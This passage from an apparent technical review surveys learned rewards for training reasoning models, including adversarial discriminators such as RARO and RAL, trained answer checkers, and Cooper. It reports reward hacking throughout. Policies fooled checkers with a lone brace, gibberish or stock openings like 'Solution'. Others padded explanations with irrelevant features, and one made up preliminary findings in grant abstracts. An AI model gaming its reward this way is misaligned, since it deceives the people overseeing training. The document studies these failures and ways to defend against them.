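and the log-odds reward is the logarithm of this ratio. If the policy solves a problem 40% of the time, a step that leaves it with an 80% chance earns log 2 = 0.69, and a mistake that leaves a 4% chance earns log 0.1 = −2.30. The discriminator therefore estimates progress towards the right answer, although no one has labelled any steps. In practice the references also include older solutions, so the estimate is only approximate. And since the answer check chooses the references, a step that reliably leads to a lucky right answer scores as well as a sound one.

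Jin and colleagues gave the discriminator's reward and a direct answer check equal weight in training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its average on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding rose from 48.9% to 57.5%. Varying the weights shows how much the discriminator contributed:

| Reward | MATH500 | AMC | MBPP (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 76.6% | 54.2% | 81.6% |
| Equal weights | 80.2% | 59.0% | 83.3% |
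| Discriminator only | 79.4% | 57.8% | 80.7% |

The discriminator alone did better than the answer check alone in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. AMC has only 83 questions, so the 4.8-point gap between the answer check and equal weights amounts to four questions. The gain on MATH500 is more reliable. Unlike the Countdown classifier, this discriminator did not ruin the policy when it was the only reward, but it kept learning from newly checked solutions throughout training.

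The same discriminator then guides search. In beam search, the policy proposes several next steps and the system keeps those with the highest scores. In tree search, the scores help decide which partial solutions to extend. To choose among complete solutions, Jin and colleagues give each one the score of its weakest step and add up the scores of solutions that share an answer. This method raised the trained policy's average on three mathematics benchmarks from 55.3% to 61.3%. With 64 samples, on solutions from four different models, the discriminator beat two existing step scorers by an average of 2.4 and 1.4 points.

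Wu and colleagues' *rePIRL* combines the two kinds of reference. It treats both Claude's solutions and the policy's correct ones as expert text, and only failed solutions as policy text. They made this change after their early adversarial runs were unstable. Adding the learned reward to an answer check raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average math score from 31.7% to 33.5%. Without the policy's correct solutions in the expert text, the average was again 31.7%. But most of the 1.8-point gain comes from two AIME problems, and it shrank to 0.7 points when Wu and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem.

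They also froze the finished discriminator and used it to train a new copy of Qwen3-4B on problems from MATH, without checking its answers. The new model became about as accurate as one trained on right answers. To discourage reward hacking, they added a penalty for solutions in the wrong format, so the learned score was not quite the whole reward.

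## RARO: telling expert answers from the model's own

RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization) trains its discriminator using only labels for each answer's source, whereas R-AIRL and AIRL-S use answer checks to prepare the discriminator's training data. Locke Cai, Max Ryabinin and Ivan Provilkov introduced RARO in *Escaping the Verifier* for tasks such as analytical writing, where expert examples are plentiful but no program can check an answer. The discriminator, called a relativistic critic, gets a question and two answers, one from an expert and one from the policy, and is trained to identify the expert's. It is a reasoning model that writes a chain of thought before its verdict, and it is trained with GRPO, as the policy is.

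### The critic reads answers, not reasoning

The policy writes its reasoning and then an answer, but the critic receives only the answer. The answer is a short expression or a number in mathematics, and the finished poem in poetry. RARO therefore rewards reasoning only for the answer it leads to, just as checking the final answer would.

In one example from a version of Countdown where the target is always 24, the policy has to make 24 from 19, 11, 48 and 6. It lists twenty attempts, and the last one, 48/(19 − (11 + 6)), is right. Along the way it gives 48/13 as 3.769 instead of 3.692 and tries one expression three times, but neither the error nor the repetition could affect the reward.

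The reasoning helps the policy find answers. Accuracy on these puzzles rose from 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens to 54.4% with 2,048, while a model trained by imitation stayed at 40.7% whatever the limit. Hiding the reasoning from the critic also prevents one kind of reward hacking, because the policy can't raise its score with tidy phrasing in its chain of thought. Yeung and Ramaswamy suspect their policy did this with a frozen classifier.

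### Three verdicts

The critic can choose either answer or declare a tie. These are the rewards in the two mathematical tasks:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

In one exchange, the puzzle was to make 24 from 20, 45, 10 and 23. The first answer was (45 − 23) + (20/10) and the second was (20 + 45 × 2) − 23. The critic calculated their values as 24 and 87 and chose the first. The first must be the expert's answer, because GPT-5 supplied the expert answers and the researchers dropped any puzzle it couldn't solve. The critic therefore received a reward of 1 and the policy received 0. The critic's reasoning didn't mention that the second answer also breaks the rules by using a 2 and leaving out the 10, so the critic might have accepted an answer that reached 24 with the wrong numbers.

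Guessing gives the critic a higher expected reward than declaring a tie only if its guess has more than a 55% chance of being right. A tie therefore means that the critic can't tell which answer is the expert's, and one of the answers may still be wrong.

When a problem has only one right answer, source labels carry much the same information as correctness labels. The expert's answer is right, so the policy's answer is wrong if it differs. A perfect critic would choose the expert's answer whenever the two differ and declare a tie whenever they match. The policy would then get 0 for every wrong answer and 0.6 for every right one, which ranks answers exactly as an answer check would. In DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, the "expert" answers are the known answers. RARO's results on DeepMath show how well a critic can replace the checking program, but the training still needs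 the answer key.

### Why comparing two answers is steadier

In a simpler version of the method, the critic judges one answer at a time. Once the policy matches the expert, this critic does no better than chance, so the policy's reward is 1 or 0 at random. In a group of 16 equally good answers, GRPO then reinforces about half and discourages the rest.

With a second answer for comparison, the critic doesn't need an estimate of how good an expert's answer to that question would be. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* also found that comparison helps. Training the discriminator to score a teacher's response above the student's, instead of classifying each response separately, raised a 3-billion-parameter student's quality score from 47.9 to 48.9.

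Even when the critic compares two answers, it has to guess if they are equally good, so RARO also lets it declare a tie. If all 16 answers tie with the expert's, each gets a reward of 0.6, their advantages are zero and the policy stops changing. If the critic rejects one of them, that answer gets an advantage of −0.56 and the others get +0.04. (RARO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.) The training signal therefore gets weaker, rather than noisier, as the policy and the expert become harder to tell apart.

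In practice, the critic also outputs ties when the policy is far from perfect. After about 150 training steps, roughly 70% of its verdicts were ties. This was probably on DeepMath, where the 1.5-billion-parameter policy finished with 41.3% accuracy on new problems. Unless the policy was much more accurate on its training problems, many of those ties must have involved wrong answers, which received the same 0.6 reward as right ones.

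### Keeping training stable

Cai and colleagues removed five parts of the method one at a time and retrained the smallest policy on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% | Stable |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% | Not reported |
| No tie option | 38.6% | Not reported |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% | Policy's reward became noisy |
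| Critic gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9% | Critic always declared a tie |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% | Rewards swung widely, then the critic always declared a tie |

In the full method, one model serves as both policy and critic, which saves memory and might let training in each role improve the other. The replay buffer stores all the policy's past answers and supplies half of the critic's comparisons. Without it, the policy could cycle through a few tricks, returning to each one once the critic could no longer detect it.

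Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the drops from separating the models and removing the tie option could be due to chance. The drops from removing the critic's reasoning or the replay buffer are more convincing, because the training curves also show the critic failing. Removing either one left accuracy close to the 35.7% that imitation reached.

The researchers also used a small KL penalty and excluded overlong outputs and invalid verdicts from the updates. They tuned the weighting of the two roles' losses for each task, giving the critic's loss eight-ninths of the weight on DeepMath. They report no tests with any of these measures removed. Changing the size of the tie rewards moved validation accuracy by less than two points.

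### How close RARO came to an answer check

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. They compared RARO with four methods that also need no verifier:

- imitation of the expert answers;
- imitation with explanations that the untrained model had added to those answers;
- preference training that favours the expert's answer over the model's own;
- a reward based on how probable the expert's answer is after the policy's reasoning.

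The table gives the best of the four for each task. The poetry figures are the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the policy's poem to the expert's.

| Task and model size | Before training | Best of the four | RARO | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
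| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 1.5B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 7.8% | n/a |
| Poetry, 3B | 0.0% | 6.6% | 17.2% | n/a |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | n/a |

RARO achieved 94% of the gain from the answer check on Countdown but only 55% to 60% on DeepMath, probably because it's easy to check whether an expression equals 24, while judging a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem. In one example, the critic worked through a double integral from the beginning, got π and chose the answer that matched. The critic and the policy are the same model, so the critic often won't be able to judge problems that the policy can't solve.

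RARO also needed more training steps on Countdown than training with the answer check did, and each step took 15% longer. On DeepMath, each step took 32% longer. The researchers selected the final version of each model by its validation score, so even the verifier-free methods relied on an answer key for that choice, or on GPT-5 for poetry.

RARO was meant for tasks like poetry. The expert poems came from the Poetry Foundation's collection, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each. RARO did much better than the alternatives, but training was less steady, with both roles' rewards and the validation score rising and falling. One possible cause is the critic's tie reward, which was 0.5 for this task. The critic's best guess is right at least half the time, so declaring a tie could not increase its expected reward.

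### Quality or style

Poetry is also where the critic could most easily learn style instead of quality. Two poems almost never match, so the critic can identify the expert's poem by any consistent difference from the policy's, such as length, line breaks or favourite words. The instructions discourage this by asking the critic to compare the poems as a professor of creative writing, but its reward depends only on finding the expert's poem. Its explanations give little indication of what it relies on. For example, in one sample it credits the winning poem with "a more static and inventive feeling".

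Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the critic's standards are hard to extract and may change during training. They didn't measure how the critic's verdicts depend on length, format or tone, and no human readers judged the poems. Comparing poems of equal length, or changing only a poem's layout, would be a simple way to test the effects of length and format.

RARO's results include some indirect evidence on whether the critic can recognise good answers, not just the expert's style. The critic chose among 16 of the policy's own answers in a knockout tournament, where knowing the expert's style is no direct help. On DeepMath, this raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%, so the critic had some ability to recognise right answers. On poetry, the same policy's win rate stayed at 25.0%, and its average quality score rose only from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100. Either the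 critic was poor at recognising better poems, or the 16 poems were too similar for the choice to matter.

*Right in the Right Way* measured the risk more directly by training a 7-billion-parameter model to fix bugs while a discriminator compared its programs with human fixes. When the discriminator's score was the only reward, the model learned to make small edits, as people do, but its accuracy did not improve. The size of an edit is easier to judge than its correctness, which requires understanding the program. Multiplying the score by the result of software tests kept the edits small and raised accuracy from 50% to 65%.

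The same study trained a model to write stories, using a discriminator and a second model that judged quality. When the discriminator read the full stories, it relied heavily on their length, which swung widely during training. Giving it short descriptions of the stories instead made training steadier. RARO's critic reads full poems, but nobody has checked whether length caused its swings.

Retraining the discriminator can limit this kind of shortcut. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) built a discriminator from eight measurable features of a chat response, including its length. When they froze the discriminator, the policy's responses grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The discriminator's AUROC fell to 0.076, meaning it almost always scored the policy's responses above the experts'. When they retrained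 it, response length stayed near 648 tokens.

RARO's critic should benefit from the same correction. But retraining doesn't always stop outputs from getting longer. Cui and colleagues found strong length inflation in standard adversarial distillation, where the discriminator also keeps learning.

### Larger judges and single answers

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* that retraining the discriminator can do more than remove shortcuts, because once the policy has matched the experts' surface features, the discriminator must find deeper differences to succeed, and a capable enough one can. Their method, RAL (Reinforced Adversarial Learning), uses a separate judge that can be much larger than the policy. Given the question and one final answer, the judge outputs the probability that the answer is a reference answer, without writing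 any reasoning.

That probability is the policy's reward. An ideal judge gives equally likely answers the same reward, so RAL doesn't need a tie option to avoid the random guesses that made RARO's single-answer version noisy.

| Task (policy size) | Judge of equal size | Largest judge | Answer check | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication (0.6B) | 86.1% | 94.9% (4B) | 93.8% | 0.5% |
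| Countdown as a coding task (1.7B) | 71.8% | 87.8% (32B) | 85.8% | 44.9% |
| Chemical formulas (8B) | 77.3% | 81.6% (32B) | 67.9% | 94.5% |

The Countdown figures are average rewards, with partial credit for readable programs that fail. The largest judges matched or beat the answer check on all three tasks, though they had more training steps. In multiplication and Countdown, the judges also didn't have to infer from examples alone what makes an answer right. The multiplication prompt described the reference answers as exact products, and the Countdown prompt listed the rules for a valid solution.

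In *Right in the Right Way*, training on the discriminator's score alone barely improved accuracy on a similar coding version of Countdown. The discriminator and the policy both had 3 billion parameters, which may explain the difference. But the demonstrations were also worse, since a tenth of them cheated by altering the tests.

Bou and colleagues then trained a policy on a task that no program can check, writing abstracts for medical research grants from the title alone, with a 235-billion-parameter judge. Readers who had biomedical doctorates or were studying for them saw a real abstract beside a generated one. They mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training, an increase small enough to be chance. Among five language models used as evaluators, the rate rose from at most 4% to about 35%, which is much stronger evidence that the abstracts had become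 more realistic.

A realistic abstract can still be false. As training went on, the policy began to support its hypotheses with preliminary findings, which it must have made up because it had only a title to work from.

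## Trained answer checkers that were fooled, and retraining them during learning

A learned checker that is given the known answer only has to decide whether the policy's answer means the same thing, not whether the solution is sound. That is much easier than judging a poem or a grant abstract, but policies have learned to fool these checkers too.

### Why researchers add a learned checker

Most answer checks are programs that compare answers using handwritten rules. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular ones on solutions by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was about 99% or higher. Recall, the share of correct answers that are accepted, was lower, ranging from 78% to 88% on the set of maths problems where the programs did worst.

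The rules reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. In one case the answer key had π/4 and the model wrote 45°, and in another the key had a binomial coefficient and the model wrote it out as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. On general science questions, the rules accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Each such rejection trains the policy away from a good solution. The rules also accepted a smaller share of correct solutions from stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the harder problems that only those models can solve.

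They therefore added a learned checker, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that rechecks the answers the rules reject and can accept them. It compares the policy's final answer with the known one and doesn't read the policy's reasoning. With the rules alone as the reward, GRPO raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on six maths benchmarks from 41.0% to 55.0%. Adding the learned checker raised it to 57.3%.

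### Better on the test, worse in training

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the checker. They had GPT-4o label about 8,000 solutions by whether their answers matched the known ones, then fine-tuned the checker on its own judgements that agreed with those labels. On answers that the rules had rejected, the checker's recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. Together, the rules and the fine-tuned checker had 98.3% precision and 97.3% recall on problems from DeepscaleR, the main training set.

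For about 450 steps of training on DeepscaleR, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's scores for the same policy. Then the reward rose sharply and GPT-4o's scores fell steeply. The same happened on two other training sets, after about 400 and 200 steps. The table compares the fine-tuned checker with general-verifier, another group's checker of the same size. The first two rows are averages over the six maths benchmarks, and the third is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a science test.

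| Training problems | Before training | Rules only | Rules and fine-tuned checker | Rules and general-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | 41.0% | 55.0% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0% | 58.7% | 55.5% | 60.6% |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4% | 41.4% | 35.9% | 45.0% |

These are the best scores from each run, so they understate how bad the policy had become by the end.

Most of the answers that fooled the fine-tuned checker were either a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. On a problem whose answer is 0.3, the policy answered with only an opening brace, "{". In its reasoning, the checker filled in the missing 0.3 from the answer key, treated the answer as {0.3}, the set containing only 0.3, and judged that set equivalent to the number. On another problem, the checker copied out a long random string and marked it as mathematically equivalent to 2039191.

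Fine-tuning may not be the only reason the checker was fooled. Its prompt included the question, while the untrained checker's prompt, at least in the fixed tests, omitted the question and contained an explicit instruction to reject nonsense such as random strings. General-verifier was also fine-tuned, and Huang and colleagues found no sign that the policy had exploited it.

### Checkers that reason and checkers that answer directly

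Huang and colleagues wrote 13 kinds of fake answer, including symbols, gibberish and sentences such as "The answer is correct", and used them to test checkers on 471 problems. The untrained checker accepted 12.3% of the fake answers on average, the fine-tuned one 18.8% and general-verifier 7.7%. All three write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Two versions of xVerify, which is trained to give its verdict directly, accepted 0.1% and 0.4%. When the larger version supplied the reward in training, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's over 550 steps.

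Huang and colleagues suggest that a checker that writes out its reasoning gives an attacker more to influence, because a misleading answer can steer that reasoning before the verdict. They also think that training a checker only to separate right answers from wrong ones teaches it to ignore irrelevant features. But xVerify differs from the other checkers in its training data as well as its output, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

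The attack tests didn't reliably predict what happened in training either. The untrained checker accepted gibberish 20.8% of the time, about twice as often as the fine-tuned one, yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy wasn't strong enough to find the untrained checker's weaknesses. The difference may also have been luck. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one of them, 5 of 10 otherwise identical training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

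Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found similar weaknesses in much larger models. In one of their training runs, the model being trained collapsed into giving responses of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the 72-billion-parameter judge kept accepting them even though it had the reference answer. They then tested ten such responses, such as a blank space or a colon, on five sets of questions. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Accepting these strings is a mistake that recurs across many problems, which is the kind Li and colleagues found training could amplify.

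In these tests, the general-purpose judges gave a one-word verdict without reasoning, so answering directly does not in itself protect a judge from being fooled. Letting the judge reason and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

The prompt may matter more. In Huang and colleagues' attack tests, the same Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of fake answers. Some of the fake answers were different, but Huang and colleagues' usual prompt for untrained models also left out the question and warned against nonsense. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their own prompt, the model's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. A judge that can see the question may work out the answer itself and then credit the response with that answer,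 much as the fine-tuned checker did with the brace.

Training can also remove this weakness. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of 20,000 solutions, which usually only announces what the solution will do, and labelled each one as wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge. It accepted the ten trivial responses 0.1% of the time, though none had appeared in its training data, and agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. The judge therefore learned to reject similar strings it had not seen, but a policy trained against it may find different ones that it accepts.

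### Cooper: updating the checker at every step

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) kept training the checker while the policy learned. Their 1.5-billion-parameter checker, VerifyRM, reads the question, the known answer and the policy's whole solution, and directly outputs a score between 0 and 1. On the maths part of VerifyBench, a test for answer checkers, VerifyRM was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 79.9% for a rule-based program.

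Cooper uses that program to find good examples for VerifyRM. On VerifyBench, the program accepted 360 solutions, of which 345 were correct, so its precision was 96%. There were 549 correct solutions in total, so its recall was only 63%. Its acceptances are reliable even though its rejections are not. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions per problem. VerifyRM scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
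2. For each problem, Cooper picks at random one solution that the program accepts. This is the positive example.
3. An assistant language model rewrites that solution so that it reaches a wrong answer. If the program still accepts the result, the assistant tries again. The rewritten solution is the negative example.
4. VerifyRM trains on these pairs to score the positive example above the negative one. Problems without a valid pair are skipped.

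The loss for each pair has the same form as the main loss in OpenAI's prover-verifier game.

Step 3 relies on the program's rejections, but 204 of the 738 VerifyBench solutions it rejected were correct. Wrong rejections are probably less common here, because the program has already accepted the original solution and the rewritten one is likely to present its answer in the same format.

Hong and colleagues trained two small models on 10,000 maths problems and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks:

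| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based program | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen VerifyRM | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The paper reports 38.9%, but the five scores behind that figure average 29.2%, so the collapse may have been worse than reported. Cooper's lead over the rule-based program is only half a point for each model and could be due to chance. More importantly, updating the checker prevented the collapse. The reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 with the frozen checker but stayed near 0.5 with Cooper.

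VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed at about 89.7% throughout Cooper's training, almost the same as the frozen version's 89.4%. The test therefore didn't distinguish the frozen checker, which ruined the policy, from the updated one, which didn't. The collapse also shows that giving a direct verdict, as xVerify does, isn't enough to make a checker safe. VerifyRM had a harder job than xVerify, though, because it read whole solutions and had no rule-based program checking answers first.

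Why the updates worked is less clear. OpenAI's retrained verifiers learned from solutions that had fooled earlier versions, but Cooper's negative examples are altered copies of correct solutions. If the policy discovers that an empty response scores well, no example directly labels that response as wrong. Perhaps frequent training on the policy's current solutions keeps the score tied to the final answer. The updated checker was also trained on altered solutions, unlike the frozen one, so this comparison, like the one in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, can't separate the benefit of new kinds of examples from the benefit of recent ones.

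Hong and colleagues list as limitations that the method needs an assistant model, extra computing, and a program that can check answers. In their experiments the assistant was a copy of the starting policy, so it brought in no knowledge from a stronger model. But the assistant has to write convincing wrong solutions, and a weak one might make errors too obvious to teach the checker much.

### V1: one model writes and checks

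In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single 4-billion-parameter model both to write programs and to check them. As a writer, it gets a reward of 1 if its program passes every test and 0 otherwise. As a checker, it receives a problem and two of its own programs, without the test results, and scores both. These scores are not used in the writer's reward, so fooling the checker does not increase that reward. Even so, joint training could collapse in two ways.

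The first is what Singh and colleagues call the "Safe Bet Collapse", in which the checker gives every program a middling score. With v for the score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and y for the truth (1 if the program passes the tests and 0 if it fails), a simple reward for each program would be

1 − |v − y|

A score of 0.5 earns the checker 0.5 whether the program is right or wrong. If the checker can't distinguish right programs from wrong ones, a confident guess also earns 0.5 on average. If it gives a program a 70% chance of being right, a score of 1 earns 0.7 on average, so 0.5 is no longer the best choice. The collapse therefore seems most likely early on, while the checker is still close to guessing.

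Singh and colleagues address this by giving the checker credit only when its score is within 0.2 of the truth. Scoring a right program 0.9 still earns 0.9, but scoring it 0.5 earns nothing. In a version that scored programs one at a time, leaving out this rule made the model's program writing collapse as well. However, under this rule a checker that is 70% sure a program is right earns the most by scoring it 1, so its scores can rank programs but aren't reliable probabilities.

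In the second collapse, the "Empty Solution Loop", the model starts writing empty or obviously wrong programs. These are easy to score correctly, so the checker gets high rewards. The writer gets no reward for an empty program, so the checker's reward presumably drives this behavior through the weights that the two roles share. Singh and colleagues prevented this by training the checker only on pairs with at least one correct program, so the checker gets no reward from a problem if every program for it fails.

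With these two rules, V1 solved more problems in a single attempt than a model trained only to write programs. It gained 8.7 percentage points on CodeContests, or about 14 of 165 problems, and 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench, or about eight and four problems. Both models were allowed eight outputs per problem in training, and V1 used half of its outputs for checking.

Comparing programs in pairs also helped the model choose among 16 of its own programs. It did 6.5 to 7.3 points better than a version trained to score them one at a time. In an example that suggests why, an untrained model scored 16 programs separately, gave 12 of them the maximum score, and chose one that was too slow. When it compared them in pairs, it chose a faster, correct one.

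Singh and colleagues also trained a version whose checker learned from programs written by the starting model instead of the current one. This version did worse on all three benchmarks. The comparison tests the effect of keeping a checker up to date more cleanly than Cooper's does, because the labels came from the same kind of tests in both versions. But it measures how well the checker selects programs, not how well it withstands a policy rewarded for fooling it.

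### Without a known answer

The checkers that Huang, Zhao, Hong and their colleagues studied were all given the known answer. A discriminator that reads only the reasoning has to judge the solution itself, so some of the remedies don't transfer. It needs to see the question, and it has no rule-based program to settle the easy cases first. Cooper's method could still train such a discriminator, but only on problems with known answers, because its positive examples depend on those answers.

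The gap between test accuracy and robustness also appears in models that score reasoning. In *VeriGate* (2026), a policy trained on the scores of a model that evaluates reasoning steps quickly earned higher scores, while the correctness of its answers barely changed. One of its solutions had a neat step-by-step format and a high score, but a basic error led to the wrong answer. A lone brace might not fool a discriminator that has no answer key to fill it in from, but a policy can find other weaknesses. Adding empty responses and stock openings to the training data as negative examples is a simple precaution for both answer checkers and reasoning discriminators.

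Test accuracy still matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the verifier that led to less reward hacking agreed with a panel of judges 92% of the time, compared with 76% to 82% for the weaker one. But even the stronger verifier gave the policy some credit that the panel rejected.

Such a test needs solutions written by the policy whose work the scorer will grade. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier working without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong solutions at first, but only 17% when a stronger model wrote them.

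## Experiments that measure true quality beside the reward

Most of the studies so far could check answers exactly but not reasoning. Researchers can use an answer key to catch a policy that fools an answer checker, but there is usually no such key for reasoning. To detect a policy that raises its reasoning score by writing text that only looks sound, they have to rely on people to read small samples or on another model to evaluate the text.

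When problems have an answer key, researchers can compare the reward with actual correctness. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on GSM8K with a frozen language model as the only source of reward. This judge decided whether each solution was correct without seeing the right answer. With a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of solutions to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% over 150 steps, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one solution that correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

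Even measured accuracy can overstate how much a policy has improved. In 11 of Wang's 12 pairings of policy and judge, the accuracy of solutions sampled during training rose at first. Wang examined four of these pairings and found that the policies were mostly just giving their most common answers more consistently. Their accuracy when always choosing the most probable token had barely changed.

### An exact standard for stated reasons

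*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can score the reasons themselves. The task is to explain the decisions of a gate, a set of access rules that allows or blocks an AI agent's actions. Each request to the gate has ten features, such as the tool, the destination, the user's role and whether the data includes credentials. Each feature has only a few possible values, so there are 124,416 possible requests, and a computer can work out the gate's decision on every one.

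A set of features is a sufficient reason for a decision if every request with the same values for those features gets the same decision. It is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any feature is removed. For example, *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a companion paper, describes a rule that blocks a request that contains credentials, goes to a public or unknown site and uses a tool that sends data out. If no other rule interferes, those three facts form a minimal sufficient reason for blocking it. The user's role is irrelevant, even if the user is an intern with earlier violations. Ten features have only 1,024 possible subsets, so a program can test them all and list every minimal reason.

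The policy receives the request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences of explanation. A program then finds which features the explanation mentions. Precision, P, is the share of those features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall, R, is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers. The exact score is

2PR / (P + R)

minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

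This measures exactly whether an explanation cites the right facts, but not whether the sentences connect those facts sensibly. Since the prompt includes the decision, the text is a justification written afterwards, not a chain of thought that leads to an answer.

### Seven flawed verifiers

Arunkumar and colleagues built seven verifiers, each with a different flaw:

- The outcome-only verifier checks whether the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
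- The sufficiency verifier rewards mentioning enough features to settle the decision, but ignores unnecessary ones.
- The recall-only verifier rewards covering a minimal reason, and also ignores unnecessary features.
- The noisy verifier misreads each feature, with a fixed probability, as mentioned when it isn't or the reverse.
- The coarse verifier can't distinguish related features, such as three kinds of sensitive data.
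- The stale verifier uses a copy of the rules with one rule missing.
- The language-model judge uses Claude Haiku, instead of a program, to find the features that an explanation mentions.

The audit of the verifiers did not use a policy. For 60 requests, each verifier scored template-generated explanations, ranging from faithful ones to padded ones that mention every feature. The selection error is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. A verifier is optimistic if it scores the template-generated explanations above their exact scores on average, and pessimistic if it scores them below.

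They then trained Qwen3-4B against each verifier for 150 steps, using a method close to GRPO. The exact scorer also graded every explanation, but its grades didn't affect training. The exact score started at 0.731 on 96 requests to gates that the policy had not trained on. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used as reward | Selection error | Average bias | Exact score after training |
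|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scorer | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Noisy, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
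| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

### Padding explanations with irrelevant facts

The policies hacked the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers by mentioning more features. A list of all ten features is always sufficient and covers every minimal reason, so neither verifier can penalise it. In the first sufficiency run, the exact score fell to 0.667 while the verifier's score for the same explanations reached 0.940.

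One explanation from late in that training, about an intern's blocked request, mentioned eight features: the intern's role, the lack of authentication, the read-only scope, the email tool, personal data, credentials, the public destination and two earlier violations. The sufficiency verifier scored it 1.00. Only three of the features belonged to a minimal reason, so its precision was 0.375. Its recall was 1, so its exact score was 0.55.

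As the explanations were padded over the two sufficiency runs, their average number of features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. Their word count fell by about ten, so a developer watching only for longer outputs would have missed the hack.

The outcome-only verifier failed differently, by giving nearly every explanation full marks. The prompt already contains the decision, so nearly every explanation included it. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the rewards in the group were equal, so the policy learned nothing.

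Random errors did about as much damage as padding once they were common enough. Plesner and colleagues' coding model tolerated reversed test results at similar rates, but here a 15% error rate applies to each of ten features, so the verifier gets at least one feature wrong in about 80% of explanations.

The language-model judge, Claude, did no measurable harm, but it only had to find which features an explanation mentioned. The exact formula did the rest of the scoring, so this result is weak evidence about judges that have to decide whether reasoning is sound.

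### How well the audit predicted the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the gap between a policy's final exact score and the average for policies trained on the exact scorer. They fitted it with

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a training signal

where β is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. A short trial run can estimate the share of steps with a signal. In the first sufficiency run this share was 0.547, so the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204. By this estimate, an optimistic verifier does more than twice as much damage as a pessimistic one with the same selection error.

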